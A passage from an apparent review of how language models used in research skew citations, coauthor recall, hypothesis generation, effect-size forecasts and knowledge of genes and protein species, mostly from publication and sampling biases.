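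Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts, half for a short literature review and half for a position piece. Every prompt showed 30 papers drawn at random and allowed at most 10 citations. In trial runs without this limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from chance.

For the chance baseline, a program picked the same number of papers as the models did, at random from each list. The twelve most-cited papers, or top tenth, received 15.6% of these random citations. This is above 10% because some papers are picked more often by chance, and the top tenth consists of those papers. When models chose, the top tenth received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of citations.

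Each model also never cited between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers, though each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. This would almost never happen by chance. A paper has a 1 in 4 chance of appearing in a prompt and, if it appears, about a 1 in 3 chance of a citation. The probability that it goes uncited in all 120 prompts is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{120} \approx 0.00003$$

The models must therefore have had stable preferences against particular papers.

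To compare these preferences, Alemohammad and colleagues computed how often a model cited each paper when it appeared in a prompt, minus the rate expected by chance. They call this list of 120 numbers the model's preference map. After correction for noise, the maps of models from different companies correlated at 0.63 to 0.70 on average. For models from the same company, the correlation was only somewhat higher, at 0.77 to 0.83. In 2.5% of the cases where a paper appeared in a prompt, all eleven models cited it. If the models had chosen independently, this would have happened in about five cases in a million.

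### Why mixing models helps only a little

An obvious remedy is to spread the work over several companies' models. But mixing averages out only the preferences that the models do not share. In a simplified version of the argument by Alemohammad and colleagues, suppose L models have equally strong preferences and their maps have an average correlation of r. If each model handles an equal share of the prompts, the fraction of the excess concentration that remains is

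$$r + \frac{1-r}{L}$$

where the excess is the concentration above chance. With eleven models and a correlation of 0.7, this gives 0.73, close to the 72% that they measured.

| Models used | Excess remaining, compared with an average model |
|---|---|
| All eleven equally | 72% |
| The best single model | 60% |
| The best weighted mixture | 55% |

The best mixture uses only the three models with the weakest concentration, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding the other eight. A user who picked the best single model would get most of the benefit.

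### Would experts choose the same papers?

Random choice is a useful baseline, but it is a poor way to pick papers for a review. Someone writing a general review of knowledge distillation has good reason to favor papers about the core method over applied ones, and the models did lean that way. For example, they favored "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and avoided a paper on detecting objects in 3D. The models' shared preference might just be good judgement if any competent reader would make the same choices.

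Alemohammad and colleagues therefore gave eight experts 53 of the prompts, with the same lists and the same limit. On these prompts, the top tenth of papers received 18.9% of the experts' citations and 24.5% to 31.9% of the models', compared with 18.7% expected by chance. The experts only selected papers, whereas the models also wrote a text. The writing does not explain the difference, because the top tenth's share was still 22.9% to 34.5% when the models only selected papers.

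The comparison with experts is the weakest part of the study. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The experts' choices were also nearly random, which may be because some of them chose quickly or because opposite tastes cancelled out when their choices were pooled. Alemohammad and colleagues calculate that the test could have missed an expert preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's. That limit applies to these experts' choices and is weak evidence of what other specialists would choose.

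The experiment also covers only one topic, from a field where models are unusually accurate. In Naser's audit, 27% of models' citations in language processing and AI failed the database check, compared with 50% in structural engineering. Agreement between models could be weaker or stronger in a field with less free text.

### Absorbed consensus or shared judgement

Follow-up tests show that the preference depends on the papers' content. Eleven models rewrote all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini then repeated the task with each set. Four sets passed checks that the wording had changed and the meaning had not. On these, GPT-5 mini's preferences correlated with its original ones at 0.96 or higher. In another test, Alemohammad and colleagues gave each title and abstract the author names, year and list positions from a different record. The preferences followed the titles and abstracts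 almost completely.

Content accounted for about 89% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's map. The invented names and years accounted for about 5%, mostly through the surnames, although a program had assigned these at random. The rest came from the order of the list and other random effects of sampling.

Alemohammad and colleagues do not establish why the models prefer certain content. The models may all have learned from reference lists in their training text that some ideas are cited far more often than others. Because models can link citations to an idea and not just to a title, rewriting the abstract would not break the link. Alternatively, the models may share a standard for what a citable paper reads like and apply it to any abstract, including one on an idea that nobody has cited.

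In a longer version of the experiment, eight of the models repeated the task over eleven more rounds, and after each round the 120 texts that a model had written were added to the pool of papers. (The Claude models did not take part, because they kept exceeding the citation limit.) The models' citation rates correlated at 0.68 for the real papers but at only 0.20 for the model-written ones. This seems to favor the explanation that the models absorbed a consensus from their training data, since no training corpus contains citations to papers a model has just written.

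However, the drop is hard to interpret. The pool grew by exactly 120 papers a round, which suggests that each model added only its own texts. If so, the comparison was between different papers, and agreement would be low under either explanation. The model-written papers also varied less in how often models cited them. After correction for noise, the spread was about 61% of that for the real papers.

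By the last of these rounds, only one paper in twelve in the pool was real. The models cited a real paper 63% of the times it appeared, up from 33% at the start, but real papers received only 16% of all citations because they seldom appeared. Part of the rise came from real papers having less competition from each other. For the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper in a list lowered another real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. Real papers may also have been better than the generated ones, so the rise does not prove a bias toward human work.

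A cleaner test would use human-written papers published after every model's training data ended. No model could have seen citations to these papers, so strong agreement between models would be evidence that they aren't simply remembering which papers are popular. But they could still have absorbed the consensus indirectly, by learning from citations to older work what a citable paper looks like. Training matched models with and without reference lists and the sentences that discuss other papers could test this. If the models trained without this text still agreed, citations in the corpus would not be the main cause.

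### Which researchers models remember

Reference lists also repeat researchers' names, so models should be more accurate about highly cited people. *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) tested this by asking three models to name the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight world regions. Half of the researchers came from the top quarter by citations and half from the bottom quarter, though all had more than 100 citations. The study measured the share of each researcher's real coauthors whose surnames the model produced.

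These are the average scores when the correct answers come from the coauthor lists on Google Scholar:

| Model | Loose matching: high-cited / low-cited | Strict matching: high-cited / low-cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.12 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.01 |

The main analysis used loose matching, which accepts surnames that are only about 60% similar. "Wang" would count as a match for "Yang", so some of the successes are probably luck. Strict matching, which requires 90% similarity, lowers every score but widens the relative gap between highly cited researchers and others, which is good evidence that the gap is real.

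Scores were much higher against OpenAlex, a larger database (0.70 and 0.35 for DeepSeek R1 with loose matching). But OpenAlex lists an average of 172 coauthors per person, compared with 15 on Google Scholar, so a guessed surname is much more likely to match by chance. The study also excluded responses in which the model gave no answer or a list that the databases did not support. If this happened more often for little-cited researchers, the true gap is larger than reported.

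In some fields and regions the gap was not statistically significant. For DeepSeek R1, these included clinical medicine and sub-Saharan Africa, but only when Google Scholar was the standard. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training text covers less-cited researchers there relatively well. The gap would also shrink if a model had little information about the region's most-cited researchers, so a small gap may not mean good coverage.

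A scientist with a Wikipedia article, press coverage or a popular book may be named on many pages of training text that citation counts don't include. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recalled facts from popular Wikipedia pages more reliably than facts from rarely visited ones, which suggests that such coverage would help a model recognize a scientist. The coauthor study did not measure this coverage, and famous scientists tend to have both many citations and a Wikipedia article. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing scientists who have similar citation counts but differ in whether they have an article.

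### Gender, country and self-citation

Evidence on gender is mixed, and the effects are small where they appear. He (2025), in *Who Gets Cited?*, gave four models the title and abstract of a paper with 20 to 48 of its real references, and asked them to select the 10 most relevant. He replaced the authors of each reference with invented men or invented women, so the same paper appeared under both. The study covered 660 papers from 22 fields. With s as the rate at which a model selected references by each gender, the measure of bias is

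$$\text{NSD} = \frac{s_{\text{men}} - s_{\text{women}}}{s_{\text{men}} + s_{\text{women}}}$$

In He's comparison of men in the minority with women in the minority, GPT-4o had a normalized selection difference (NSD) of 0.042, where zero means equal treatment. It selected the men's papers about 9% more often. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku instead tended to favor whichever gender was in the majority. An instruction not to favor men or the majority reduced the bias only modestly.

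When a list contained equal numbers of men and women, none of the models showed a significant gender bias. A general preference for male authors should also appear in a balanced list, so GPT-4o may be reacting to the list's composition in a way the study does not explain. Real lists are seldom balanced, so the effect could still matter.

Models that recommend researchers from memory may simply reproduce the existing balance of gender, race and country among leading scholars. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. They compared the answers with a list of leading scholars compiled from citation counts and their own judgement. The proportions did not differ significantly from those in the list. All three models named somewhat more researchers from developing countries than were on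 the list, but this difference was not significant either.

Men dominate the comparison list, so a model that matches it adds no further tilt toward men but still mostly recommends them. The choice of comparison also affects the study's results on papers. Tian and colleagues chose the comparison papers partly for their high citation counts, so almost any other selection would have had fewer citations on average. The models' recommended papers did have fewer, but this doesn't contradict the Matthew effect.

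Kalhor and Mashhadi report that, in their earlier work, model-generated coauthor lists showed no gender bias but included too many white and Asian names and were more accurate for researchers from those groups.

Human authors often cite their own earlier work. Among the references GPT-4o suggested that exist, significantly fewer were self-citations than in the human lists, even though the prompt named the paper's authors. The rate still varied between fields much as it does in human lists. A model gains nothing from promoting an author's earlier papers, but limited memory may also contribute, since most of those papers are too obscure for a model to recall. Less self-citation by established authors could help newcomers, but they could still lose out because the models favor well-known papers.

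### What search tools change

Many AI research assistants now search a database before they cite, which largely solves the problem of invented references. When Alemohammad and colleagues supplied the papers, invented references accounted for at most 1.2% of any model's citations. In Naser's audit, rates of unconfirmed citations ranged from 11% to 57%. A search can also find papers that a model would be unlikely to remember, such as one published last week or one with only three citations.

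The search tool then adds its own ranking. If it puts highly cited papers first, or covers only papers whose full text is free, the others never reach the model. The larger study by Algaba and colleagues suggests that models with search may have effects similar to those of earlier academic search engines. The model also writes the search terms, and may use the vocabulary of the best-known work on a topic. None of the studies above measured these effects in a live search tool.

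Even with search, a model still has to pick a few papers from those it finds. In the experiments with supplied lists, which isolate this step, models shared a strong preference for certain content, and authors' names had a weaker effect. If researchers cite the papers that models suggest, those papers will appear more often in later training text, which could strengthen the preference in future models.

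Developers could hide authors' names from the model while it chooses papers, which would remove the gender cue that He studied but do little about the preference for certain content. Allowing longer reference lists might do more, since the concentration disappeared in the trial runs with no limit on length. But in those runs the model avoided favoritism by citing most of the available papers, which is impractical when a search returns thousands.

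## Which hypotheses models propose and why null results are rare

Most of the papers that language models are trained on report that something had an effect. Null results, findings that an expected effect or difference is absent, are much less likely to be published. When researchers asked 26 models to propose hypotheses, the models hardly ever suggested that an effect would be absent. Scientists seldom suggest this either, but every model did so even less often.

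### Publication bias

Publication bias is the tendency of scientists and journals to publish positive findings more often than null results. The unpublished studies are usually called the "file drawer", a term the psychologist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1979. Measuring the bias requires a list of all the studies that scientists ran, including unpublished ones. Franco and colleagues had such a list in 2014 for social science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, reports that strong results in this group were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up. About two-thirds of the null results never became a manuscript, according to Lee (2026) in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, so much of the filtering happens before studies reach a journal.

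The table combines figures that Lee collected with a count of abstracts by Bao and colleagues.

| Literature | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Many disciplines, 2005 (peak year) | Papers with a positive result | 88.6% |
| Psychology, standard papers | Papers with a positive result | 96% |
| Psychology, Registered Reports | Papers with a positive result | 44% |
| Machine learning for fluid equations | Articles claiming to beat standard methods | 93% |
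| Medicine, 2010–2025 | Abstracts with no null statement | 74% |
| Social science, 2010–2025 | Abstracts with no null statement | 77% |

The last two rows use a different measure from the others, because they exclude any paper with even one sentence about an absent effect.

The most informative comparison is between the two psychology rows, which differ by 52 points. A journal accepts a Registered Report before anyone knows the results, so a null result cannot prevent publication. The difference probably overstates the effect of this rule, since scientists may choose the format for riskier ideas. In the fluid research, 79% of the claims of superiority relied on a weak baseline, so some of the positive results came from easy comparisons.

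When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% replicated. In preclinical cancer research, a team reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies. Rates this low are hard to reconcile with a literature in which almost every hypothesis is supported. A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong, though, because the second study may have been too small or have differed in some detail.

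### How 26 models compare with scientists

Bao and colleagues started from 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each paper's hypotheses, background and research question, and discarded any background or question with a sentence that closely resembled one of the paper's hypotheses. They then gave the 26 models only the background and the question, and each model proposed as many hypotheses as the paper contained.

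The study counted only "substantive" null hypotheses, which predict that an effect will be absent, and not the formal "no difference" hypothesis that a statistical test tries to reject. "Bilingualism has no effect on executive function once socioeconomic status is controlled" would count. In one of the paper's examples, the human hypothesis is that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months does not alter their hostility toward the other party. GPT-4o proposed that more opposing content reduces hostility, and o3 proposed that the effect depends on how partisan people already are.

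The authors stated a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. These are the counts for some of the models in a random sample of 10,000 papers:

| Source | Papers with a null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
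| o3 (reasoning) | 2 |
| Deep Research (reasoning, with web search) | 1 |

The gap is about one percentage point, but the authors proposed nulls at least three times as often as any model in the sample. Giving the models the full introduction and related work made no consistent difference. The gap also appeared for 2026 journal articles that had no preprint, where the authors' rate was 1.0% and no model's exceeded 0.35%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed a null, none of the models did.

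Reasoning models are near the bottom of the table, with few nulls. Bao and colleagues suggest that reasoning might help a model see when an absent effect would be informative, but these counts show no such benefit. OpenAI's training methods might explain the pattern, since most of the reasoning models in the sample came from OpenAI and its non-reasoning model, GPT-4o, proposed equally few nulls. But the pattern also appears in DeepSeek's two models, with 20 nulls from the non-reasoning model and 5 from the reasoning one.

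A classifier detected the nulls from their wording, with 99.5% accuracy in tests. It flagged only one o3-mini response in 10,000, so its false-alarm rate, at least on model-written text, must be far below the 0.5% test error rate, which would be too high for measuring rates below 0.1%. It could still miss nulls with unusual wording, because it was trained mainly on sentences with obvious phrases such as "no effect".

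The human authors also had the advantage of writing their papers after seeing the data, and some may have presented an unexpected null result as a prediction. A model without the data has less reason to predict a null in any particular study. This could explain why models miss the authors' nulls, but not why they propose so few overall. A model that reproduced the frequencies in the literature would still propose nulls for about 1% of papers, even if it chose the wrong papers.

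### How varied the hypotheses are

To measure diversity, Bao and colleagues converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They then subtracted the numbers for the background and question to find how far, and in what direction, the hypothesis moved from that starting point. Hypotheses from reasoning models were more spread out than those from non-reasoning models (an average spread of 0.15 against 0.09 with one of the methods). Reasoning models and human authors did not differ significantly.

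Given the same paper, non-reasoning models also tended to propose similar hypotheses, and two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies. Using several non-reasoning models would therefore add less variety than one might expect, much as mixing models did little to spread out citations.

The diversity result is weak evidence about scientific defaults. Each model answered once per paper, so the spread mostly reflects variation between papers, not the range of answers a model would give to one question. The method also does not separate the object of a study from the proposed relation or mechanism. A model could suggest mice for every experiment and still score as diverse if the proposed mechanisms varied. Reasoning models' hypotheses were widely spread, yet very few were null.

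### What scientists thought of the ideas

The researchers invited 112,101 authors to judge five model-written hypotheses based on their own papers. Of these, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, the author scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

Authors were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were likely to be true. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Highly cited authors rated the quality of the hypotheses about the same as other authors did, but were less willing to pursue them. All the authors knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the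 ratings may partly reflect attitudes to AI.

Scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, but three models using the same scale rated most hypotheses in the upper middle. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. Telling the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

Two of the models also compared the authors' hypotheses with model-written ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave the model-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The authors did not rate their own hypotheses, so these scores show that the models rate the two kinds of text differently, not which kind is more novel.

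Model-written hypotheses got their lowest ratings in social science, though the differences between fields were small. Thin coverage in the training text doesn't appear to be the cause, since the Dolma sample described earlier contained 71% of the three-word sequences in the social science material, compared with 66% for biology and 65% for chemistry. That check was crude, however, and used only 100 papers per field. Bao and colleagues suggest that social scientists work with competing theories, so a sensible hypothesis from one school can look wrong to a member of another. This explanation fits the ratings, but the study did not test it, and social scientists may be stricter raters.

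### Where the shortage of null hypotheses comes from

Publication bias is a natural explanation for why models rarely predict null results. Pretraining trains a model to predict the text in its corpus, and if researchers leave most null results unpublished, the corpus will contain few sentences that predict or report an absent effect. Bao and colleagues favor this explanation.

Publication bias explains why models propose few null hypotheses, but not why they propose fewer than scientists do. Papers in the 2026 journal sample were subject to the same bias, and 1.0% of them still stated a null hypothesis. Some other factor must therefore push the models' rate below the literature's.

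Bao and colleagues suggest that rare forms of reasoning fade when a model compresses its training data. Decoding could have a similar effect. Suppose a model has learned the human rate exactly and gives a null hypothesis a probability of 1%. In the simplest case, where the choice between a null and an ordinary hypothesis is a single step, a temperature of 0.5 reduces this to

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.99^2} \approx 0.0001$$

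or one paper in 10,000. Real hypotheses take many steps to write, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest sharpening of the model's preferences could produce rates like those in the table. Running the same prompts at several temperatures would test the idea.

Post-training could sharpen preferences in the same way if raters favor typical answers. Bao and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using the journal articles. The tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71.1% and 91.0% fewer nulls than their base models, while the tuned version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

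These results are evidence against post-training as the sole cause, since the OLMo model barely changed, but post-training could still be responsible in the other two. If a base model matched the authors' rate of 1.0%, a 91% drop would bring it to 0.09%, well within the range for the finished assistants, but the relative changes do not show whether the base models started that high. Base models also follow instructions poorly, so it is uncertain how well their output represents the hypotheses they would favor.

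No one has retrained a model after removing null results from its corpus, or adding more, to see whether its hypotheses change. Until someone does, publication bias remains a plausible cause that fits the evidence. Post-training probably also contributes in some models.

AI use may also be making null results rarer in the literature. Across 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with at least one null statement had been rising before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It then fell, especially in medicine, where more research involves AI. Language editing is unlikely to be the reason, because the share of null statements stayed the same when Claude Opus 5.5 polished 100,000 older abstracts. The study had no way to identify which authors had used AI to choose their questions, so the timing is suggestive at most. If AI did contribute, later training corpora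 would contain even fewer null results.

### The null result gap

Chauhan proposes a way to express how misleading a literature is. The null result gap is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate:

$$\Delta = P(\text{presented as positive}) - P(\text{true or replicates})$$

For psychology, Chauhan takes the share of published hypotheses that look supported to be 0.92 and uses the replication rate of 0.36 as the share that would hold up if retested, a gap of 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates of this gap are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

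The gap is easy to understand, but its inputs are weak. The 0.92 figure is assumed for the whole literature, while 0.36 comes from one set of 100 studies. The formula also treats every failed replication as a false hypothesis, and it combines null results missing from the record with false positives, which call for different remedies.

Chauhan then argues that an "AI scientist", a system that searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and evaluates them, would enlarge the gap at each stage. Multiplying one factor per stage gives

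$$1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 2.18$$

Chauhan got this figure by multiplying assumed values, not by measuring a deployed system. The values are loosely based on related research, such as studies of selective publication and of biased automated judges, and Chauhan calls them first-order estimates. Smaller values give 1.52 or 1.33. But the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the result can never show that a system reduces the gap, as one that searched registries for failed trials might. The calculation shows how small biases would compound if they all pointed the same way, but it is still unknown whether they do in a real system.

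### Whether models predict effects that are too large

A model trained mostly on successes might overestimate the chance of success. Lee has proposed, but not run, a direct test in which models estimate the chance of success for each of 200 to 500 clinical trials, using only the information available when the trial started. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports the closest result, from asking four models how likely phase 3 cancer trials were to be completed. Their average forecasts ranged from 0.658 to 0.714, while the actual completion rate was 0.754, so every model was slightly pessimistic. However, a completed trial can still find that the drug has no effect, so this result doesn't show whether models are optimistic about trial results.

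Better evidence comes from simulations of experiments on people. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 published psychology and management experiments. The simulated effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the originals, and only 19.44% of the model's confidence intervals contained the original effect. A later version of the study covered 156 experiments and three models. Cui and colleagues report that when the original experiment had found no significant effect, the models produced one 68–83% of the time.

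Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used a similar method on 70 US survey experiments in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, matching or beating human forecasters. The final version of that research also found the predictions were systematically too large, so a model can rank effects well and still exaggerate them.

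Publication bias could cause this exaggeration, but so could the way simulated participants answer. Studies often report a standardized effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation s of individual answers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

If two groups differ by half a point and s is 1, the effect is 0.5. If a model gives nearly the same answers for every simulated participant and s falls to 0.1, the same difference becomes an effect of 5. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) reports this inflation at low temperatures, where 12 effects were larger than 4 and one reached 21.6. No effect in the human studies exceeded 2. Low variation also makes small differences statistically significant, so it may explain many of the effects that Cui and colleagues found in models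 where people had shown none.

Newer models that forecast results directly, without simulating participants, do much better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomized trials. The studies' results first appeared after each model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

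The forecasts were also close to the right size. If they were correct on average at every size, a line relating actual effects to forecasts would have a slope of 1. The slopes for the three newest models were between 0.86 and 0.90, which suggests only mild exaggeration.

But this test could not detect all the optimism that publication bias might cause. It includes a registered study only if the study's results become public, so the forecasts are scored against the same filtered record that models learn from. A model that expected every trial to succeed, including those whose disappointing results are never released, would still score well on the trials with public results. A fair test would need the results of every registered study, published or not.

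### Spotting studies that fail to replicate

If models have learned how people usually behave, they might reveal which published findings are unreliable. Saynova and colleagues tested this on 14 studies that a large project had repeated with human participants. Nine of the 14 had replicated. Four models, three of them small open ones, each produced 1,000 simulated responses per study. A study counted as replicable if the simulated effect was significant and in the original direction.

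Among settings that gave usable output for most studies, Mistral 7B did best, with an F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines precision (the share of studies labeled replicable that did replicate) with recall (the share of replicable studies that the model found). On the 11 studies with usable output, Mistral's precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.71, which implies that it correctly labeled three of the four failures as not replicable and mislabeled two of the seven successes.

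By F1 score, the model did no better than a program that calls every study replicable. On the same 11 studies, that program would have a precision of 7/11 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.78, though it would miss all the failures. The models seem able to pick out weak findings, but they also reject many good ones. For instance, the study counted identical simulated answers as a failure to replicate. With only four or five real failures, one different answer would change the result considerably.

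The models here rarely reproduced the unreliable effects, whereas those in the study by Cui and colleagues often produced effects where people had shown none. The two studies used different experiments and mostly different models, so they don't support a general claim that simulated participants produce too many positive results.

Models already do fairly well at a different task, checking a study's existing data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a model that reanalyzed the original data reached the same conclusion as the original authors in 80% of studies. In the subset that people had also reanalyzed, the figures were 95% for the model and 83% for the people. Reanalysis can catch errors in a study's analysis, but it cannot show whether the effect would appear in new data.

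### Proposed remedies

Chauhan and Lee want scientists to publish more failures in a form that models can use. Chauhan proposes databases that record each null result with its hypothesis, protocol, effect size and confidence interval. A "corpus card" accompanying research done with AI would state what share of the claims in the system's sources are null or failed results and whether the system filters out retracted papers. Neither idea has been tested on hypothesis generation.

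Lee warns that unsorted failures could mislead a model. An experiment may find nothing because the effect is absent or because it had too few subjects, and a model that treats both as evidence of absence will rule out good ideas. Lee therefore proposes labeling each failure by its cause and comparing models given only successes, only failures, both, or both with labels. This experiment has not been done yet either.

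The best evidence that training on failures helps models comes from chemistry. Lee cites a 2025 study by Toniato and colleagues in which adding failed reactions to a language model's training data made it better at predicting reaction outcomes. But a null result in psychology often lacks the clear meaning of a failed reaction in a laboratory record.

Another approach trains models on raw data instead of published conclusions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 past experiments. On studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better. Individual responses contain evidence of null results even when a paper's abstract does not mention them. But this approach does not recover experiments that nobody shared.

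To improve how models judge ideas, Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of hypotheses from their survey, each pair rated by the same scientist. On new pairs in biology, it picked the one the scientist had scored higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best existing model of this type scored between 49% and 55%, about the same as guessing. General-purpose models did better when asked to compare two ideas directly (53–61%), but their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question. For comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agreed about which was better 61% of the time.

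Training on expert ratings can therefore make a model better at telling ideas apart the way scientists do, but it may not lead the model to propose more null hypotheses. The scientists in the survey preferred ideas that were probable and close to their own work, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to avoid the same risks. Ratings of well-chosen null hypotheses would help more, but models propose so few that an ordinary survey would collect hardly any.

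## Uneven knowledge of genes, species, materials and human populations

Scientists have studied some genes, organisms and materials far more than others, and this can bias a model trained on their work. The model may have learned less about a neglected gene than about a famous one, and so answer more questions about it wrongly. Or it may have learned enough about both genes to answer questions well, but still suggest the famous one whenever it could suggest either. More data about the neglected gene should narrow a gap in knowledge, but it might not change a preference for the famous gene, because in that case the model can already answer questions about the neglected one.

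### Genes

In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) used public databases to write more than 540,000 questions about more than 190,000 human genes. Only about 20,000 human genes code for proteins, but the count is higher because the databases also list other kinds of genes and many provisional entries. They tested 27 models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on a sample of 2,710 questions. For multiple-choice questions, they put the correct answer in each position in turn.

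They sorted the genes by their symbols. A symbol that starts with "LOC" marks a predicted gene that has no standard name yet, and few papers in the PubMed database discuss such genes. The study compared them with all other genes on three multiple-choice tasks. On each task, the models were substantially more accurate on the genes with standard names. (The paper plots this gap without stating its size.)

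Models learn rare facts poorly, so a shortage of papers about the LOC genes could explain the result. But Huang and colleagues point out that the names differ too. A model could pick "tumor necrosis factor" as the full name of TNF by matching letters, but it can't do that for a gene called "LOC" followed by a string of digits. Every little-studied gene in this comparison also has an uninformative name, so the results can't separate the two explanations. A better test would use only genes with standard names and compare those with many papers to those with few.

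For some questions the databases had no entry, so the correct choice was "no right answer". Most models chose this correctly more often when the question was about a gene's synonyms than when it was about the gene's location on a chromosome. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because synonyms are mostly a matter of words, whereas a location is a fact the model has to have learned.

Extra training on medical text did not help much either. On the seven question types both models completed, Google's MedGemma 27B averaged 44.9 points and the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B averaged 47.7. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes contain few of the structured details the benchmark tests. If so, training on a table of gene locations might fill the gap where more papers of the same kind would not.

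Models also gave incomplete answers to questions with several correct answers, such as which proteins are related to a gene. Most of their choices were correct, but they left out many other correct options. They may have chosen well-known proteins more often, but the study does not report which proteins they omitted.

### Protein models and the species they learn from

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Each of the 20 standard amino acids has its own letter, so scientists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from databases of these strings. Models in the widely used ESM family learn by filling in amino acids hidden during training.

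A trained model can give any protein a likelihood score. For a protein x with L amino acids, the score is the average log-probability the model gives each amino acid when it sees only the others:

$$\text{PLL}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

PLL stands for pseudo log-likelihood. A model that guessed at random among the 20 amino acids would score log(1/20), or about −3.0, and one that predicted every amino acid correctly and with certainty would score 0.

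Protein engineers use the same probabilities to compare a mutated protein x′ with the original:

$$f(x',x) = \sum_{t\in T}\left[\log P(x'_t \mid x_{\setminus t}) - \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})\right]$$

where T is the set of changed positions. Engineers often treat a positive value as a sign that the mutated protein will work better, because evolution tends to remove versions that work badly. But the value also depends on which species are in the database.

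Suppose a database holds 1,000 versions of an enzyme. At one position, 950 versions from ordinary bacteria have glutamine, and 50 from hot-spring bacteria have glutamate, which helps the enzyme withstand heat. If a model trained on these sequences cannot tell from the rest of the sequence where an enzyme comes from, it gives glutamine a probability of 0.95. Replacing glutamate with glutamine then raises the model's score by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, even though it makes the enzyme less stable.

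Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that the models systematically gave higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, whatever the type of protein. They rated each species using Elo, the system that ranks chess players. When two species' versions of a protein were compared, the one with the higher likelihood won. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein.

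Ding and Steinhardt trace much of the bias to the databases, which contain far more sequences from some species than from others. A rarely sequenced species can still benefit from well-sampled relatives, because related species have similar proteins. Ding and Steinhardt therefore also counted the sequences of other species, giving less weight to more distantly related ones. These weighted counts explained more of the bias than raw counts did. The evidence is a correlation across existing models, and some species' proteins may also be easier to predict for other reasons. Only retraining models on different proportions of species would settle how much the counts matter.

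The bias affects protein design because a common method repeatedly changes a protein to raise the likelihood a model assigns to it. If the protein comes from a heat-loving organism, these changes can move it toward the version found in better-sampled species. Ding and Steinhardt found that designs could lose tolerance to heat and salt, though their heat results use predicted melting temperatures, not laboratory measurements. Valence Labs notes that the bias may matter less when designing proteins for humans, mice or the bacterium *E. coli*, since databases cover these species well.

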